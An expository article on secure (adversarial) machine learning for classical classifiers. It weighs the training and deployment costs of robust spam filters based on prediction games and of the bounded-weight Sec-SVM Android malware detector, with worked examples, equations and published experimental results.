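# What secure learning algorithms cost to train and run, and whether the cost keeps them out of use

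## What secure learning is and where its costs arise

Secure learning is the part of machine learning that deals with attacks on classifiers. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate email. A secure learning algorithm trains the classifier to keep working when someone manipulates its inputs or training data. The classic applications are spam filtering, malware detection, network intrusion detection and biometric identification, because in each case somebody gains from a wrong decision.

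In their survey *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli date the field's first work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that changing a few words could get spam past a filter. Interest grew sharply after 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues made neural networks mislabel images by altering them so slightly that people could barely see the difference. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on the subject in the two years before their survey. Researchers have named three obstacles to using the resulting defences: they rest on strong theoretical requirements, are hard to implement, and scale badly to large problems.

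### A spam filter and a sender who adapts

Suppose a filter gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, subtracts 1, and marks the message as spam if the result is zero or more. This is a linear classifier. Training on old mail has produced these weights: "free" +2.5, "winner" +1.5, "claim" +0.5, "invoice" −1.0, "meeting" −2.0. A message with the words "free", "winner" and "claim" scores 4.5 − 1 = 3.5, so the filter marks it as spam. The sender then misspells "free", which removes 2.5 points, and adds the word "meeting", which removes another 2.0. The score falls to −1.0 and the message gets through, though a reader still understands the offer.

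Training correctly gave "free" a heavy weight, because the word did separate spam from other mail in the old messages. But ordinary training relies on future messages resembling past ones. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, call this the stationarity assumption and point out that an adaptive adversary breaks it, because the sender looks at what the filter does and writes the next message accordingly. The usual tests of a classifier miss this problem because they measure accuracy on held-back old data, and so rely on the same assumption.

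The designer can retrain on the new messages, but the sender can then change tactics again. Biggio and Roli describe one such exchange. In 2005 spammers began putting their text inside images, where word-based filters could not find it. Designers responded with software that reads text from images, and the spammers added random noise to the images to defeat it.

In *evasion*, the attacker changes an input at test time so that the trained classifier mislabels it, for example by rewriting a message to get past a spam filter. In *poisoning*, the attacker inserts or alters training data so that the classifier learned from it fails. For example, a spammer can send spam full of ordinary business words, so that a filter trained on it treats those words as signs of spam and discards legitimate mail.

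### Stating the attack and measuring the defence

No classifier withstands an attacker who can do anything. A defence therefore needs a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker's knowledge can range from the whole classifier, including its weights (a "white-box" attack), to only the answers it returns to queries (a "black-box" attack). The *perturbation budget* is the largest change to an input that the threat model allows, measured by a stated distance. For the spam filter, the distance could be the number of words added or removed. For images, it is usually a measure of the difference between pixel values.

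The budget has a practical basis. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Adversarial Linear Support Vector Classification* (2019) explains that a spam message changed too much may no longer serve the spammer's purpose. Malware must also keep working after its author disguises it. But the budget is still a modelling choice, and a real attacker may exceed it.

Once a threat model is set, accuracy can be measured in three ways. Suppose the filter correctly labels 980 of 1,000 unaltered test messages. Its *clean accuracy*, the share of unmanipulated inputs classified correctly, is 98%. Suppose a particular attack with a budget of two words leaves 680 messages correctly labeled. The filter's *robust accuracy*, the share still classified correctly under a stated attack within the budget, is 68%. Now suppose a mathematical argument shows that the filter labels 550 of the messages correctly and that no two-word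 change can alter those labels. Its *certified accuracy*, which requires a proof or a high-confidence statistical guarantee, is 55%. The filter's accuracy under the worst possible two-word attack lies between 55% and 68%.

The gap matters because a high robust accuracy may only mean that the attack was weak. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack got 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear classifier, and they suspected that the nonlinearity gave protection. Biggio and Roli recount that their group then built an attack that follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input changes the classifier's score fastest. Šrndić and Laskov later used that attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

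### The extra work in the training objective

Ordinary training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ of a scoring function $f$ by solving

$$\min_{w,b}\; R(w) + C\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is a training example, $y_i$ is its correct label (+1 for spam, −1 for legitimate mail), and the loss $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the score moves to the wrong side. The term $R(w)$ penalizes extreme weights, and $C$ sets the balance between this term and the loss. A common loss is the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y_i f(x_i))$.

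Secure learning against evasion replaces each example by the worst version of it within the budget $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_{w,b}\; R(w) + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{x_i':\, d(x_i,x_i')\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(y_i, f(x_i')\big).$$

This is the min-max objective. The inner maximisation represents the attacker and the outer minimisation the designer. In the spam case, the inner maximisation applies only to spam, since the spammer cannot edit other people's mail. The example message scores 3.5 as written, so its hinge loss is zero and ordinary training has no loss left to reduce on it. After the worst two changes it scores −1.0 and its loss is 2, which pushes training to rely less on "free" and "meeting".

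The added work comes from searching for that worst version. Training must run this search for every example and repeat it as the weights change, because new weights have new weak points. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are about 50 million ways to change two of them in a single message.

How much of this search is really necessary depends on the classifier. In a linear filter each word contributes to the score separately, so the worst two changes are simply the two that lower the score most, and sorting the weights finds them. If the budget limits the size of a change $\delta$ in some norm, the maximum even has a formula:

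$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \max\big(0,\,1-y f(x+\delta)\big) = \max\big(0,\,1-y f(x)+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big),$$

where $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm, which measures how far a change of unit size can move the score. When the budget limits the summed change over all words, the dual norm is the largest single weight. The attacker has vanished from the calculation and left behind a penalty on large weights. Biggio and Roli credit Xu and colleagues with the general result for linear support vector machines, a standard type of linear classifier, and note that it lets designers approximate expensive secure methods with cheap ones. An Android malware detector with bounded weights exploits the same idea.

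Neural networks have no such formula. Their designers usually approximate the inner maximum with a series of gradient steps. Each takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so the total grows with the number of steps. Gradient steps find a bad input, but it need not be the worst one, so a network trained this way comes without a proof that it is robust. A certificate of robustness needs a calculation that may overstate what the attacker can do but never understates it.

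### Three barriers and the people who name them

Researchers were complaining that secure learning was impractical before it was used on neural networks at any scale. Biggio and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the few theoretical models of adversarial classification did "not yet provide practical guidelines and tools" for designers. This is an early form of the implementation barrier, but the complaint is about missing guidance and doesn't include an estimate of how much labour a designer would need.

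The theoretical barrier is clearest in work that treats training as a game between classifier and attacker. In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) explain that such a method assumes each side knows the other's costs and options and acts rationally. The theory guarantees a single equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side would want to leave, only if the cost functions are also smooth and convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima) and meet a further condition. They call it unrealistic to assume, as is common, that the attacker has full knowledge of the chosen classifier. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) makes a related objection, that most earlier defences perform below the optimum because they either ignore the attacker's ability to adapt or assume an attacker whose aims are the exact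 opposite of the defender's.

Some of these requirements do more harm than others. Assuming that the attacker knows everything is cautious, but a defence built on that assumption may lose some accuracy for no benefit. If the assumption about what the attacker wants is wrong, the defence is designed for the wrong attack. The convexity conditions may matter least, since Rota Bulò and colleagues found that their classifiers still performed well where the conditions for a unique equilibrium might not hold.

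Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) make the best-known statement about scaling in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, where they say that their method, unlike earlier secure learning techniques, remains efficient and scalable on large datasets. They only imply that the earlier techniques scale poorly, and their experiments compare detection rates but not training times. One of those techniques, which averages many linear classifiers, evidently scaled to 30,000 training applications with 10,000 features each, since Demontis and colleagues ran it on a dataset of that size themselves.

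Biggio and Roli give the fullest argument. They repeat the doubt about full knowledge and add that real attackers may not pursue the objectives that the games assume. They also explain that scale is a problem because, as the number of features grows, a method that learns from simulated attacks may need too many simulations to represent what attackers could do. *FADER* (2020), a paper on rejecting manipulated inputs, repeats both points in nearly the same words, so it adds little independent evidence. Biggio and Roli also co-wrote the 2014 paper, the 2016 paper on randomized games and the malware paper. Much of the case for the three barriers therefore comes from one circle of researchers, who were usually introducing a method of their own.

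Other game-theoretic work supports the concern about scale, mostly by proposing ways to address it. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (2020) notes that an earlier framework, ACRA, works only with generative classifiers, which model how the data in each class arise, and proposes a more efficient approach for large problems. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) starts from the number of classifiers a defender could choose. If $V$ is the set of possible inputs, there are $2^{|V|}$ classifiers, one for each way to label the inputs. Randomized classifiers reduce the dimension of the problem to $|V|$, but with just twenty yes-or-no features $|V|$ is already about a million.

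Each of these works names one or two of the barriers, and the list of three combines them. The general worry continued after the early papers. A research seminar at Dagstuhl (2022), the German computer-science centre, still had on its agenda whether anyone can design defences that are useful in practice.

### What "expensive" can mean

A secure method can be cheap in one respect and dear in another, so it helps to keep five costs apart.

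- Training computation is the work of fitting the classifier. The averaging method that Demontis and colleagues tested trains 50 linear classifiers, each on 80% of the examples and half of the features. If training time grows in proportion to both, that is about 20 times the work of training one. A filter that needs frequent retraining incurs this cost every time.
- Inference cost is the computation needed for each prediction once the classifier is in use. For the same averaging method it does not rise at all, because the average of 50 linear classifiers is itself one linear classifier.
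- Extra data may mean more labelled examples, or fresh samples of real attacks. Biggio and Roli mention honeypots, online services that their operators leave vulnerable on purpose in order to collect new spam and malware.
- Lost clean accuracy falls on ordinary users even when nobody attacks. Biggio and Roli describe a robot-vision system that rejected suspicious images: the defence helped only against small manipulations and caused some additional errors on untouched images. At a mail provider that handles a million legitimate messages a day, half a percentage point more false alarms would mean 5,000 more lost messages daily.
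- Engineering time goes into writing the threat model, building the attacks that test the defence, and tuning the classifier against them. For poisoning the tests are themselves heavy on computation, since gradient-based attacks on the training data require repeated retraining.

Faster hardware reduces the first two costs but does little for the last two. When people say a defence "does not scale", they usually mean the first cost, but the person who runs the filter may care far more about the fourth.

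### When a cost blocks adoption

Cost keeps a defence out of a product only if someone considered the defence, declined it because of the cost, and would otherwise have used it. Neither low use nor a large, well-measured cost is enough to show that this happened.

If a mail provider does not use robust training that would take ten times as long as its present method, cost may not be the reason, even though the provider saves money. Perhaps nobody raised the idea, or perhaps the engineers considered it and doubted that it worked. They would have had grounds for doubt. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) cites the finding of Athalye and colleagues that most proposed defences relied on gradient obfuscation without their designers realising it. These defences made the gradient useless to the attacker but left the model's weak points in place. An attacker can get around this, for instance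 by training a substitute model and attacking that.

The provider may instead have another way to deal with the problem. Biggio and Roli concede that in some applications, reacting to attacks with quick detection and frequent retraining is more convenient and effective than preparing for future ones. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) adds the options of changing the larger system around the classifier and having a manager accept the risk. Under the third condition, the training cost is the obstacle if the provider would adopt robust training once it took no longer than the present method. It is not the obstacle if the provider would still decline because nightly retraining already catches enough spam.

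The test is strict and excludes one case that people might reasonably want to count. A team may never look at a defence because it has heard that all such methods are slow. This case fails the first condition, even though cost, or at least a belief about cost, kept the defence out of use. The belief may be false or out of date, and a faster algorithm will not help a team that never hears of it. Measurements of training time can show whether it would be reasonable to refuse a defence because of its cost. Showing that anyone did refuse one for that reason requires evidence about decisions, such as interviews with the people who build and run these systems.

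## Spam filters trained as a game against the sender

The min-max objective assumes a spammer who wants only to harm the filter, but most spammers want their mail delivered cheaply. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) therefore gave each side its own cost function and used the filter found at the game's equilibrium. Their method is a good test of the complaint about theoretical requirements because they state each requirement and try the method on real mail.

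### Two players with separate costs

The learner chooses the filter's weights $w$. The other player, the data generator, stands for everyone who sends mail. It rewrites the training emails $x_1,\dots,x_n$ into new versions $x_1',\dots,x_n'$, which represent the mail the filter will meet later. In Nash logistic regression, the simpler of the paper's two versions, and with every email counted equally, the costs are

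$$J_L(w,x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i w^\top x_i'}\big)+\frac{\rho_L}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

$$J_S(w,x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\big(1+e^{\,w^\top x_i'}\big)+\frac{\rho_S}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x_i'-x_i\|^2.$$

The learner's cost $J_L$ rises when an email scores on the wrong side for its label $y_i$. The sender's cost $J_S$ rises when any email scores high, whatever its label, because a blocked message is a loss to whoever sent it. The second term in $J_S$ penalizes every change to the original text, and $\rho_S$ sets the weight of that penalty.

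The spam message from the earlier example scored 3.5 as written and −1.0 after the sender disguised "free" and added "meeting". These changes raise the learner's loss on that message from 0.03 to 1.31 and lower the sender's loss from 3.53 to 0.31. The sender's penalty for altering two words is exactly $\rho_S$, so making both changes is better for the sender than leaving the message alone only if $\rho_S$ is below about 3.2.

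A Nash equilibrium is a pair $(w^*, x'^*)$ in which $w^*$ gives the lowest $J_L$ against the rewritten emails $x'^*$, and $x'^*$ gives the lowest $J_S$ against the filter $w^*$. After training, the designer keeps $w^*$ and discards the rewritten emails. With ordinary word features, the result is still a linear filter, so classifying a message takes no more computation than with any other linear filter, and all the extra computation is in training.

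The sender's side of the equilibrium has a simple form. Setting the gradient of $J_S$ to zero gives

$$x_i' = x_i-\frac{\sigma(w^\top x_i')}{\rho_S}\,w, \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sender moves each email's features in the direction opposite to the filter's weights. The factor $\sigma$ scales this move and is near 1 for an email with a high score and near 0 for one with a very low score, so spam moves far and ordinary mail hardly moves.

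### The requirements, held against real spam

The argument for playing the equilibrium holds only if both players are rational and know each other's cost functions, they move at the same time, and the game has only one equilibrium.

Brückner and colleagues defend the assumption of simultaneous moves by arguing that mail providers do not publish full descriptions of their filters. This is partly fair, but a spammer can open an account with the provider and see which test messages arrive. The researchers recommend a different game when the sender learns about the filter first, and repeated rounds of the same game when the provider keeps retraining.

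Knowledge of the cost functions is a harder assumption to defend. The provider has to choose a value for $\rho_S$, the sender's penalty for changing text. Brückner and colleagues trained on 400 messages from the oldest mail and tried to tune $\rho_S$ on somewhat newer mail. Its value made almost no difference on that mail but mattered much more on the later mail used for testing. They concluded that $\rho_S$ is difficult to estimate without labelled mail from the future or some outside knowledge of the sender. For the remaining experiments, they fixed it at 8 for Nash logistic regression and at 2 for their other version, the Nash support vector machine.

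The form of the sender's cost function is also a guess. When each feature records whether a word is present, the squared distance is the number of words added or removed, so dropping "the" counts as much as dropping the name of the product. Rational play also requires spammers to minimise this function, though some may just reuse whatever template worked last month.

A unique equilibrium matters because the provider and the spammer cannot coordinate their choices. If there are two equilibria, the provider may prepare for one while the spammer plays the other, and either side can then do arbitrarily badly.

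To guarantee a single equilibrium, the theory adds conditions on the mathematics:

- The losses must be convex and twice differentiable. A plain count of errors fails this test, and so does the hinge loss, which has a corner. The logistic loss passes. For the support vector machine, Brückner and colleagues built a "trigonometric loss" that rounds off the corner with a piece of a cosine curve.
- The regularisers, meaning the penalty on large weights and the charge for changing text, must be strongly convex, so that they curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. The squared lengths in the formulas above do.
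- The sets of possible moves must be compact and convex, which means closed, bounded and without gaps. Real email fails here, because a word is either in a message or not. The paper lets the modelled sender use fractions of words. This gives the sender extra freedom and makes the filter somewhat more defensive than it need be.
- The two players' losses must have the same curvature at every score. The paper calls this "a crucial restriction". The logistic pair satisfies it, since $\log(1+e^{z})$ and $\log(1+e^{-z})$ have identical second derivatives.
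- The two penalties must be large enough together. With equal weight on every email, $\rho_L\rho_S\ge 1$ is sufficient for Nash logistic regression.
- Either both players weigh each email equally, or the cost of changing one email does not depend on the changes to others. Spammers work from templates, so one edit alters thousands of messages together. A model that included this would have to fall back on equal weights.

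The first two conditions are easy for a designer to meet, because standard losses and penalties satisfy them or nearly do. The curvature condition is more restrictive, because choosing the learner's loss largely fixes the shape of the sender's. Evidence about real spammers can then enter mainly through the weights on individual emails. Under the condition on the penalties, if senders can easily change their text, $\rho_S$ is small and the filter must keep its weights small as well.

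Finally, the model treats all senders, from botnet operators to people writing to their families, as one player. It leaves out competition between spammers, and it lets legitimate senders rewrite their mail to get past the filter, which few apart from newsletter publishers would do. Letting legitimate senders do this does little harm. On mail from an email service provider, the equilibrium of Nash logistic regression involved about 22 word additions and 31 deletions per spam message, against roughly one of each per legitimate message. Legitimate mail already scores low, and the formula for the sender's move changes low-scoring mail little.

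### A proof that failed

Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, stated conditions under which the game has exactly one equilibrium. Christian Kanzow, a mathematician at Würzburg, later found a flaw in their proof and became a co-author of the 2012 paper that repaired it.

The proof concerned a matrix called the pseudo-Jacobian. It records how each player's gradient changes when either player moves. If this matrix is positive definite everywhere, meaning that $z^\top J z>0$ for every nonzero vector $z$, there is only one equilibrium. The 2009 argument split the matrix into two parts, showed that the eigenvalues of each part had positive real parts, and inferred that the sum was well behaved too. That inference is invalid, as a small example shows:

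$$\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\4&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&4\\4&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices on the left have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has eigenvalues 6 and −2. The argument also had a second gap, because positive eigenvalues would not have guaranteed that the sum was positive definite when the pseudo-Jacobian is generally not symmetric. For example, the first matrix above, $M$, has a positive eigenvalue, but $z^\top M z=-2$ for $z=(1,-1)$.

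The replacement theorem splits the pseudo-Jacobian into three parts and proves directly that one is positive definite and the other two are positive semidefinite. The three proofs require the conditions on curvature, penalties and weights. The flaw had survived publication at a leading machine-learning conference, so an engineer at a mail company could hardly have been expected to catch it. The repaired theorem is much easier to use, however, because for the two published versions a designer only has to multiply two numbers.

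The condition is sufficient but seems stricter than necessary, at least on the data Brückner and colleagues tested. They restarted their algorithms from random points on samples of 400 emails, and the runs reached the same equilibrium whenever the condition held. The runs still did when the product of the penalties was as little as a quarter of the required value. At lower values, some runs failed to converge or began to approach different equilibria.

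### Ten million unknowns

An ordinary linear filter with 1,000 features has 1,000 weights to learn, however many emails it trains on. In the game, the modelled sender also chooses a new value for every feature of every email, which adds 10 million variables if there are 10,000 emails. Storing them takes only about 80 megabytes, but the training algorithm has to adjust all of them repeatedly, and each adjustment changes the problem of choosing the filter's weights.

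The paper reduces the computation partly by describing the emails more compactly. A set of $n$ emails spans at most $n$ independent directions, so $n$ coordinates per email are enough to preserve all the similarities among them. The service provider's mail had 541,713 distinct word features, and for a sample of 400 messages the compact description reduces the sender's variables from about 217 million to 160,000. The saving shrinks as the sample grows, because the number of variables can rise with the square of the number of emails. At 3,200 emails, the largest sample in the timing experiment, there are about 10 million variables. The compact description also restricts the modelled sender to combinations of the training emails, so this sender cannot introduce a misspelling that none of them contains.

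Brückner and colleagues offer two algorithms for finding the equilibrium. The first works out each player's best reply to the other's current choice, moves both players part of the way towards those replies, and repeats. It usually needs only a few rounds, but each round requires solving several complete optimisation problems. Its total running time was up to 150 times that of the corresponding ordinary classifier.

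The second algorithm avoids those inner problems. It takes a trial step along both players' gradients, measures the gradients again at the trial point, and uses the new gradients for the real step. Measuring again helps because two players who each follow their own gradient can circle an equilibrium without reaching it. Each round takes little computation, but the method often needs several thousand rounds. The experiments did not show which algorithm is faster.

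Some of this burden comes from the algorithms' generality. The published algorithms treat the whole rewritten training set as unknown because they allow for other cost functions. According to the formula for the sender's best reply, each email moves along a single direction, $-w$, by an amount that depends on one unknown number, so there are only 10,000 variables against a fixed filter instead of 10 million. The solvers for a related game, described below, are fast because they eliminate the sender's variables.

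### How the filters did on real mail

The experiments used four collections of email in date order: 169,612 messages from the service provider, 128,117 from public mailing lists with spam added, 108,178 from the researchers' own mail, and 75,496 from TREC 2007, a public benchmark. They evaluated filters by F-measure, which combines the share of flagged messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter flags. A perfect filter scores 1.

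In one experiment, the researchers trained an ordinary logistic regression and a Nash logistic regression on 400 emails each, then tested both on unchanged mail and on mail they had rewritten according to the sender's equilibrium strategy.

| Collection | Ordinary filter, unchanged mail | Nash filter, unchanged mail | Ordinary filter, rewritten mail | Nash filter, rewritten mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
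| Service provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

The Nash filter always performs better against the sender it was trained to face, but how much it loses on unchanged mail varies a lot. On the mailing lists it loses 0.003 on unchanged mail and gains 0.018 under attack, which is a good trade. On the service provider's mail it loses 0.033 and gains 0.013. If all mail were either unchanged or rewritten in this way, the provider would benefit only if senders rewrote their mail more than about 70% of the time.

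A second experiment is more convincing because it used real later mail instead of a simulated attack. The researchers trained on old mail and tested on 20 successive batches of later mail from each of four collections. The Nash support vector machine did significantly better than the ordinary one in 65 of the 80 batches and significantly worse in 2. It also did better than Invar-SVM, a worst-case method which assumes that the sender deletes the most damaging words, in 57 batches and did worse in 3. On TREC 2007, which covers only a few months, the methods performed about equally well. The results show that the method helped with real changes in mail over several years, but they do not prove that the game captured spammers' behaviour, because spam also changes for reasons other than evasion, such as new products and new seasons.

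In one experiment, the advantage of the game-trained filters shrank as the training set grew from 50 to 3,200 emails. Brückner and colleagues conclude that the benefit is greatest for small and medium samples. A large mail provider has plenty of labelled mail, so it would need the most computation for the smallest gain.

### Letting both sides randomise

In 2016, Rota Bulò and colleagues relaxed the game by letting each side choose a probability distribution. The learner picks an average value and a spread for each weight, the sender does the same for each feature of each email, and both try to minimise their expected costs. Averaging smooths out the corner in the hinge loss, so the learner can be a standard support vector machine rather than a specially built replacement. An equilibrium exists if the expected costs are continuous and satisfy a weak form of convexity.

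They chose not to require a unique equilibrium. A designer can always guarantee one by raising the penalties enough to satisfy the theorem, but they argue that this could produce a worse filter. Heavy penalties constrain both the filter and the simulated attacker, and a filter trained against a weak attacker learns a loose boundary around legitimate mail.

Their spam test also casts doubt on the earlier method. They trained on 1,000 TREC 2007 emails with 1,000 word features, and let an attacker with full knowledge of the filter alter a growing number of words in each spam message. With the false-alarm rate held at 1%, the Nash support vector machine was no more secure than an ordinary one, but the randomised version and Invar-SVM were more secure than both. These two had spread their weights more evenly, so the attacker had to change more words to lower the score by the same amount.

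The two tests used different opponents, so this result does not necessarily contradict the 57-to-3 result over Invar-SVM. Brückner and colleagues used real later mail, whose senders probably knew little about the filter. Rota Bulò and colleagues simulated an attacker with full knowledge and tuned every method against that attacker. The Nash filter did well against the first opponent and poorly against the second, so a provider would need to know which one it faces, as the theory assumes it does.

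Randomising also makes the problem larger. Every quantity needs both an average and a spread, so the example with 10,000 emails grows to 2,000 variables for the learner and 20 million for the sender.

### When the sender moves second

The other way to relax the rules is to drop simultaneous moves. In a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game, the provider commits to a filter and the sender responds after seeing it. This fits the case of a spammer who can test messages against the filter. Brückner and Scheffer introduced this version for prediction in 2011, according to *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021). Training becomes a bilevel problem, in which the learner minimises its loss assuming the sender will choose its best response to the filter.

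Bilevel problems are generally NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the problem's size. Wang and colleagues say that this severely limits the use of such games in practice. Changing the order of moves removed one doubtful assumption but made the computation harder.

Progress came from a special case with squared losses. The sender wants email $i$ to receive the score $z_i$ and pays $\gamma$ times the squared distance for changing it. The best reply then has an exact formula, and the score of the rewritten email is

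$$w^\top x_i'=\frac{w^\top x_i+\alpha z_i}{1+\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\|w\|^2}{\gamma}.$$

The new score is a weighted average of the original score and the one the sender wants. If $\alpha=1$, a spam message that scored +1 and whose sender wants −1 ends up at 0. Larger filter weights raise $\alpha$ and let the sender move the score further, so the learner has a reason to keep them small. The rewritten emails no longer appear in the problem, which leaves only the filter's weights and one additional number.

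Even so, the first exact method for this case, published by Bishop and colleagues in 2020, was slow. It had to solve about 30 large optimisation problems in succession, and the computation per step grew with the cube of the number of features. Wang and colleagues showed that one such problem is enough, and then reduced it to a much smaller one. With 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, the older method took 7,496 seconds (about two hours) and theirs took 0.37 seconds, making it about 20,000 times faster. This excludes a preparatory matrix decomposition, which took another 0.41 seconds. With that included, their method was a little under 10,000 times faster.

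The decomposition became the next bottleneck. *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2022) removed it by turning the problem into a search over the surface of a sphere. The running time then depends on the number of nonzero entries in the data. This should suit email, since each message contains only a tiny part of the vocabulary and so has few nonzero entries.

Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026) present another solver in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*. With 15,000 examples and 30,000 features, it took 0.68 seconds on a laptop, compared with 342 seconds for the 2021 method and 1.35 seconds for the best earlier iterative solver. But those data were extremely sparse, with about three nonzero features per example, probably far fewer than a typical email would have. On dense data with 10,000 features, the new solver was only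 about twice as fast as the 2021 method. It was also slower than the earlier iterative solver on the largest sparse problems, where examples far outnumbered features.

For this version of the game, training computation is no longer a serious obstacle. The speed depends on the squared loss, which is a poor fit for spam filtering because it penalises a filter for being too confident about an obvious spam message. Wei and colleagues list other losses and nonlinear predictors as future work. Neither paper tests the solvers on spam. Wei and colleagues used real datasets on wine quality, buildings, insurance and blog comments, and the real data that Wang and colleagues report in detail were the wine and blog sets. Even with faster solvers, the provider must still supply the sender's price $\gamma$ and the score the sender wants for each email.

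### Deployment

In 2023 Google reported that Gmail was using RETVec, which turns text into numbers in a way meant to withstand deliberate misspellings and similar tricks. A filter with a fixed word list treats "fr3e" as an unknown word and does not add the 2.5 points it would give "free". If the two spellings receive nearly the same numbers, the filter still adds most of those points. Unlike the game approach, this does not require the designer to estimate the sender's costs or prove anything about equilibria. But the protection is narrower, since representing misspelled words better does not stop a spammer from adding "meeting" to lower the score.

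None of the papers on prediction games discussed here reports a filter in use, though a provider could have used one without publishing the fact. STRATO AG, a German web-hosting company, helped fund the 2012 work, and one of the four collections used in that work came from a working mail service. The paper does not report whether anyone at the company or the mail service considered adopting the filter, or what objections they might have had. Running time may have been one, but a provider with millions of labelled emails could also have declined because it expected little gain.

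## An Android malware detector made robust at low cost

Prediction games grow large because training involves computing how the sender would rewrite every email. Demontis and colleagues left the attacker out of the training problem. Their secure support vector machine (Sec-SVM) fits an ordinary linear classifier but limits how large any single weight can be. They tested it on Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps that two of them had helped create in 2014.

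### How Drebin classifies an app

Drebin uses static analysis, meaning it examines an app without running it, and is light enough to run on a phone. It first collects the hardware components, requested permissions, app components and filtered intents declared in the app's manifest file. Filtered intents are the events and requests the app responds to. Drebin then searches the compiled code for restricted system calls, the permissions those calls use, suspicious system calls and network addresses.

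Each item becomes a yes-or-no feature. For example, the feature for permission to send text messages is 1 if an app requests it and 0 otherwise. Drebin computes the score $f(x)=w^\top x+b$ and labels the app as malware if the score is zero or more. A standard support vector machine sets the weights by minimising the hinge loss plus a penalty on the squared length of $w$. *Android HIV* (2018) reports that in its original evaluation, on 5,560 malicious and 123,453 benign apps from 2010 to 2012, Drebin detected 94% of the malware with 1% false positives.

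### Why even weights help

Suppose an attacker changes $K$ features of an app $x$ and produces $x'$. A yes-or-no feature can change by at most 1, so the score can fall by no more than the sum of the $K$ largest weights:

$$f(x)-f(x')\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}|w_{(k)}|\;\le\;K\max_j |w_j|,$$

where $|w_{(1)}|\ge|w_{(2)}|\ge\dots$ are the weights in order of size. Each change therefore lowers the score, on average, by at most the largest weight. If the sizes of the weights add up to 1, the largest of $d$ weights is at least $1/d$, and it is exactly $1/d$ only when all of them are equal in size. Equal weights thus give the smallest possible value for the most damage one change can do.

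Suppose two detectors each check an app for ten features, add up the weights of the features it has, and subtract 5. A score of 0 or higher counts as malware. The uneven detector gives one feature a weight of 5.5 and the other nine a weight of 0.5 each, while the even detector gives all ten a weight of 1. A malicious app with all ten features scores 5 on either detector. To evade the uneven detector, the attacker only has to remove the heavy feature, which lowers the score to −0.5. To evade the even detector, the attacker has to remove six features, because removing five only lowers the score to 0.

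However, even weights can make a detector miss malware. A malicious app that has only the heavily weighted feature scores 0.5 on the uneven detector, which catches it, but −4 on the even one, which does not. If that feature really is strong evidence of malware, flattening the weights discards some of that evidence.

### One extra constraint in training

Sec-SVM solves the same problem as the standard support vector machine, with a lower and an upper bound on each weight:

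$$\min_{w,b}\;\frac12 w^\top w+C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\,1-y_i f(x_i)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_k^{\mathrm{lb}}\le w_k\le w_k^{\mathrm{ub}}\ \text{for every } k.$$

The original objective is convex, and the bounds confine the weights to a box, which is also convex. Adding the bounds therefore creates no false minima where training could get stuck.

Demontis and colleagues train the detector by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few randomly chosen examples at a time. After each step, the algorithm moves any weight outside its allowed range back to the nearest bound. This takes one pass through the weights, as the ordinary update already does. A prediction game in its direct form would give the modelled attacker a variable for every feature of every app, or 300 million variables for the 30,000 training apps and 10,000 features in their experiment. Sec-SVM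 adds no such variables. Even without measured training times, this supports the claim that it scales.

The bounds on the weights also provide a guarantee without extra computation. In the experiment, the largest weight averaged 0.5 for Sec-SVM and 2.5 for the ordinary detector. With a largest weight of 0.5, an app that scores 5 points above the threshold is still classified as malware after any ten changes. With a largest weight of 2.5, the guarantee covers only two changes.

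### Two changes against fifteen

The experiment used 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. The labels came from VirusTotal, a service that checks a file with many antivirus scanners. An app counted as malicious if at least five scanners flagged it and as benign if none did. In each of ten runs, the researchers drew 30,000 apps for training and another 30,000 for simulated attackers who had to build their own copy of the detector. They tested on the rest. The apps had more than a million distinct features. The researchers kept only the 10,000 whose frequency differed most between malware and benign apps, which hardly affected Drebin's accuracy.

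The strongest simulated attacker knew the detector's weights and changed the most influential features first. It could add any feature and, in a harsher test, also remove features from the code. It could not remove anything from the manifest, because an app stops working properly without the permissions it needs.

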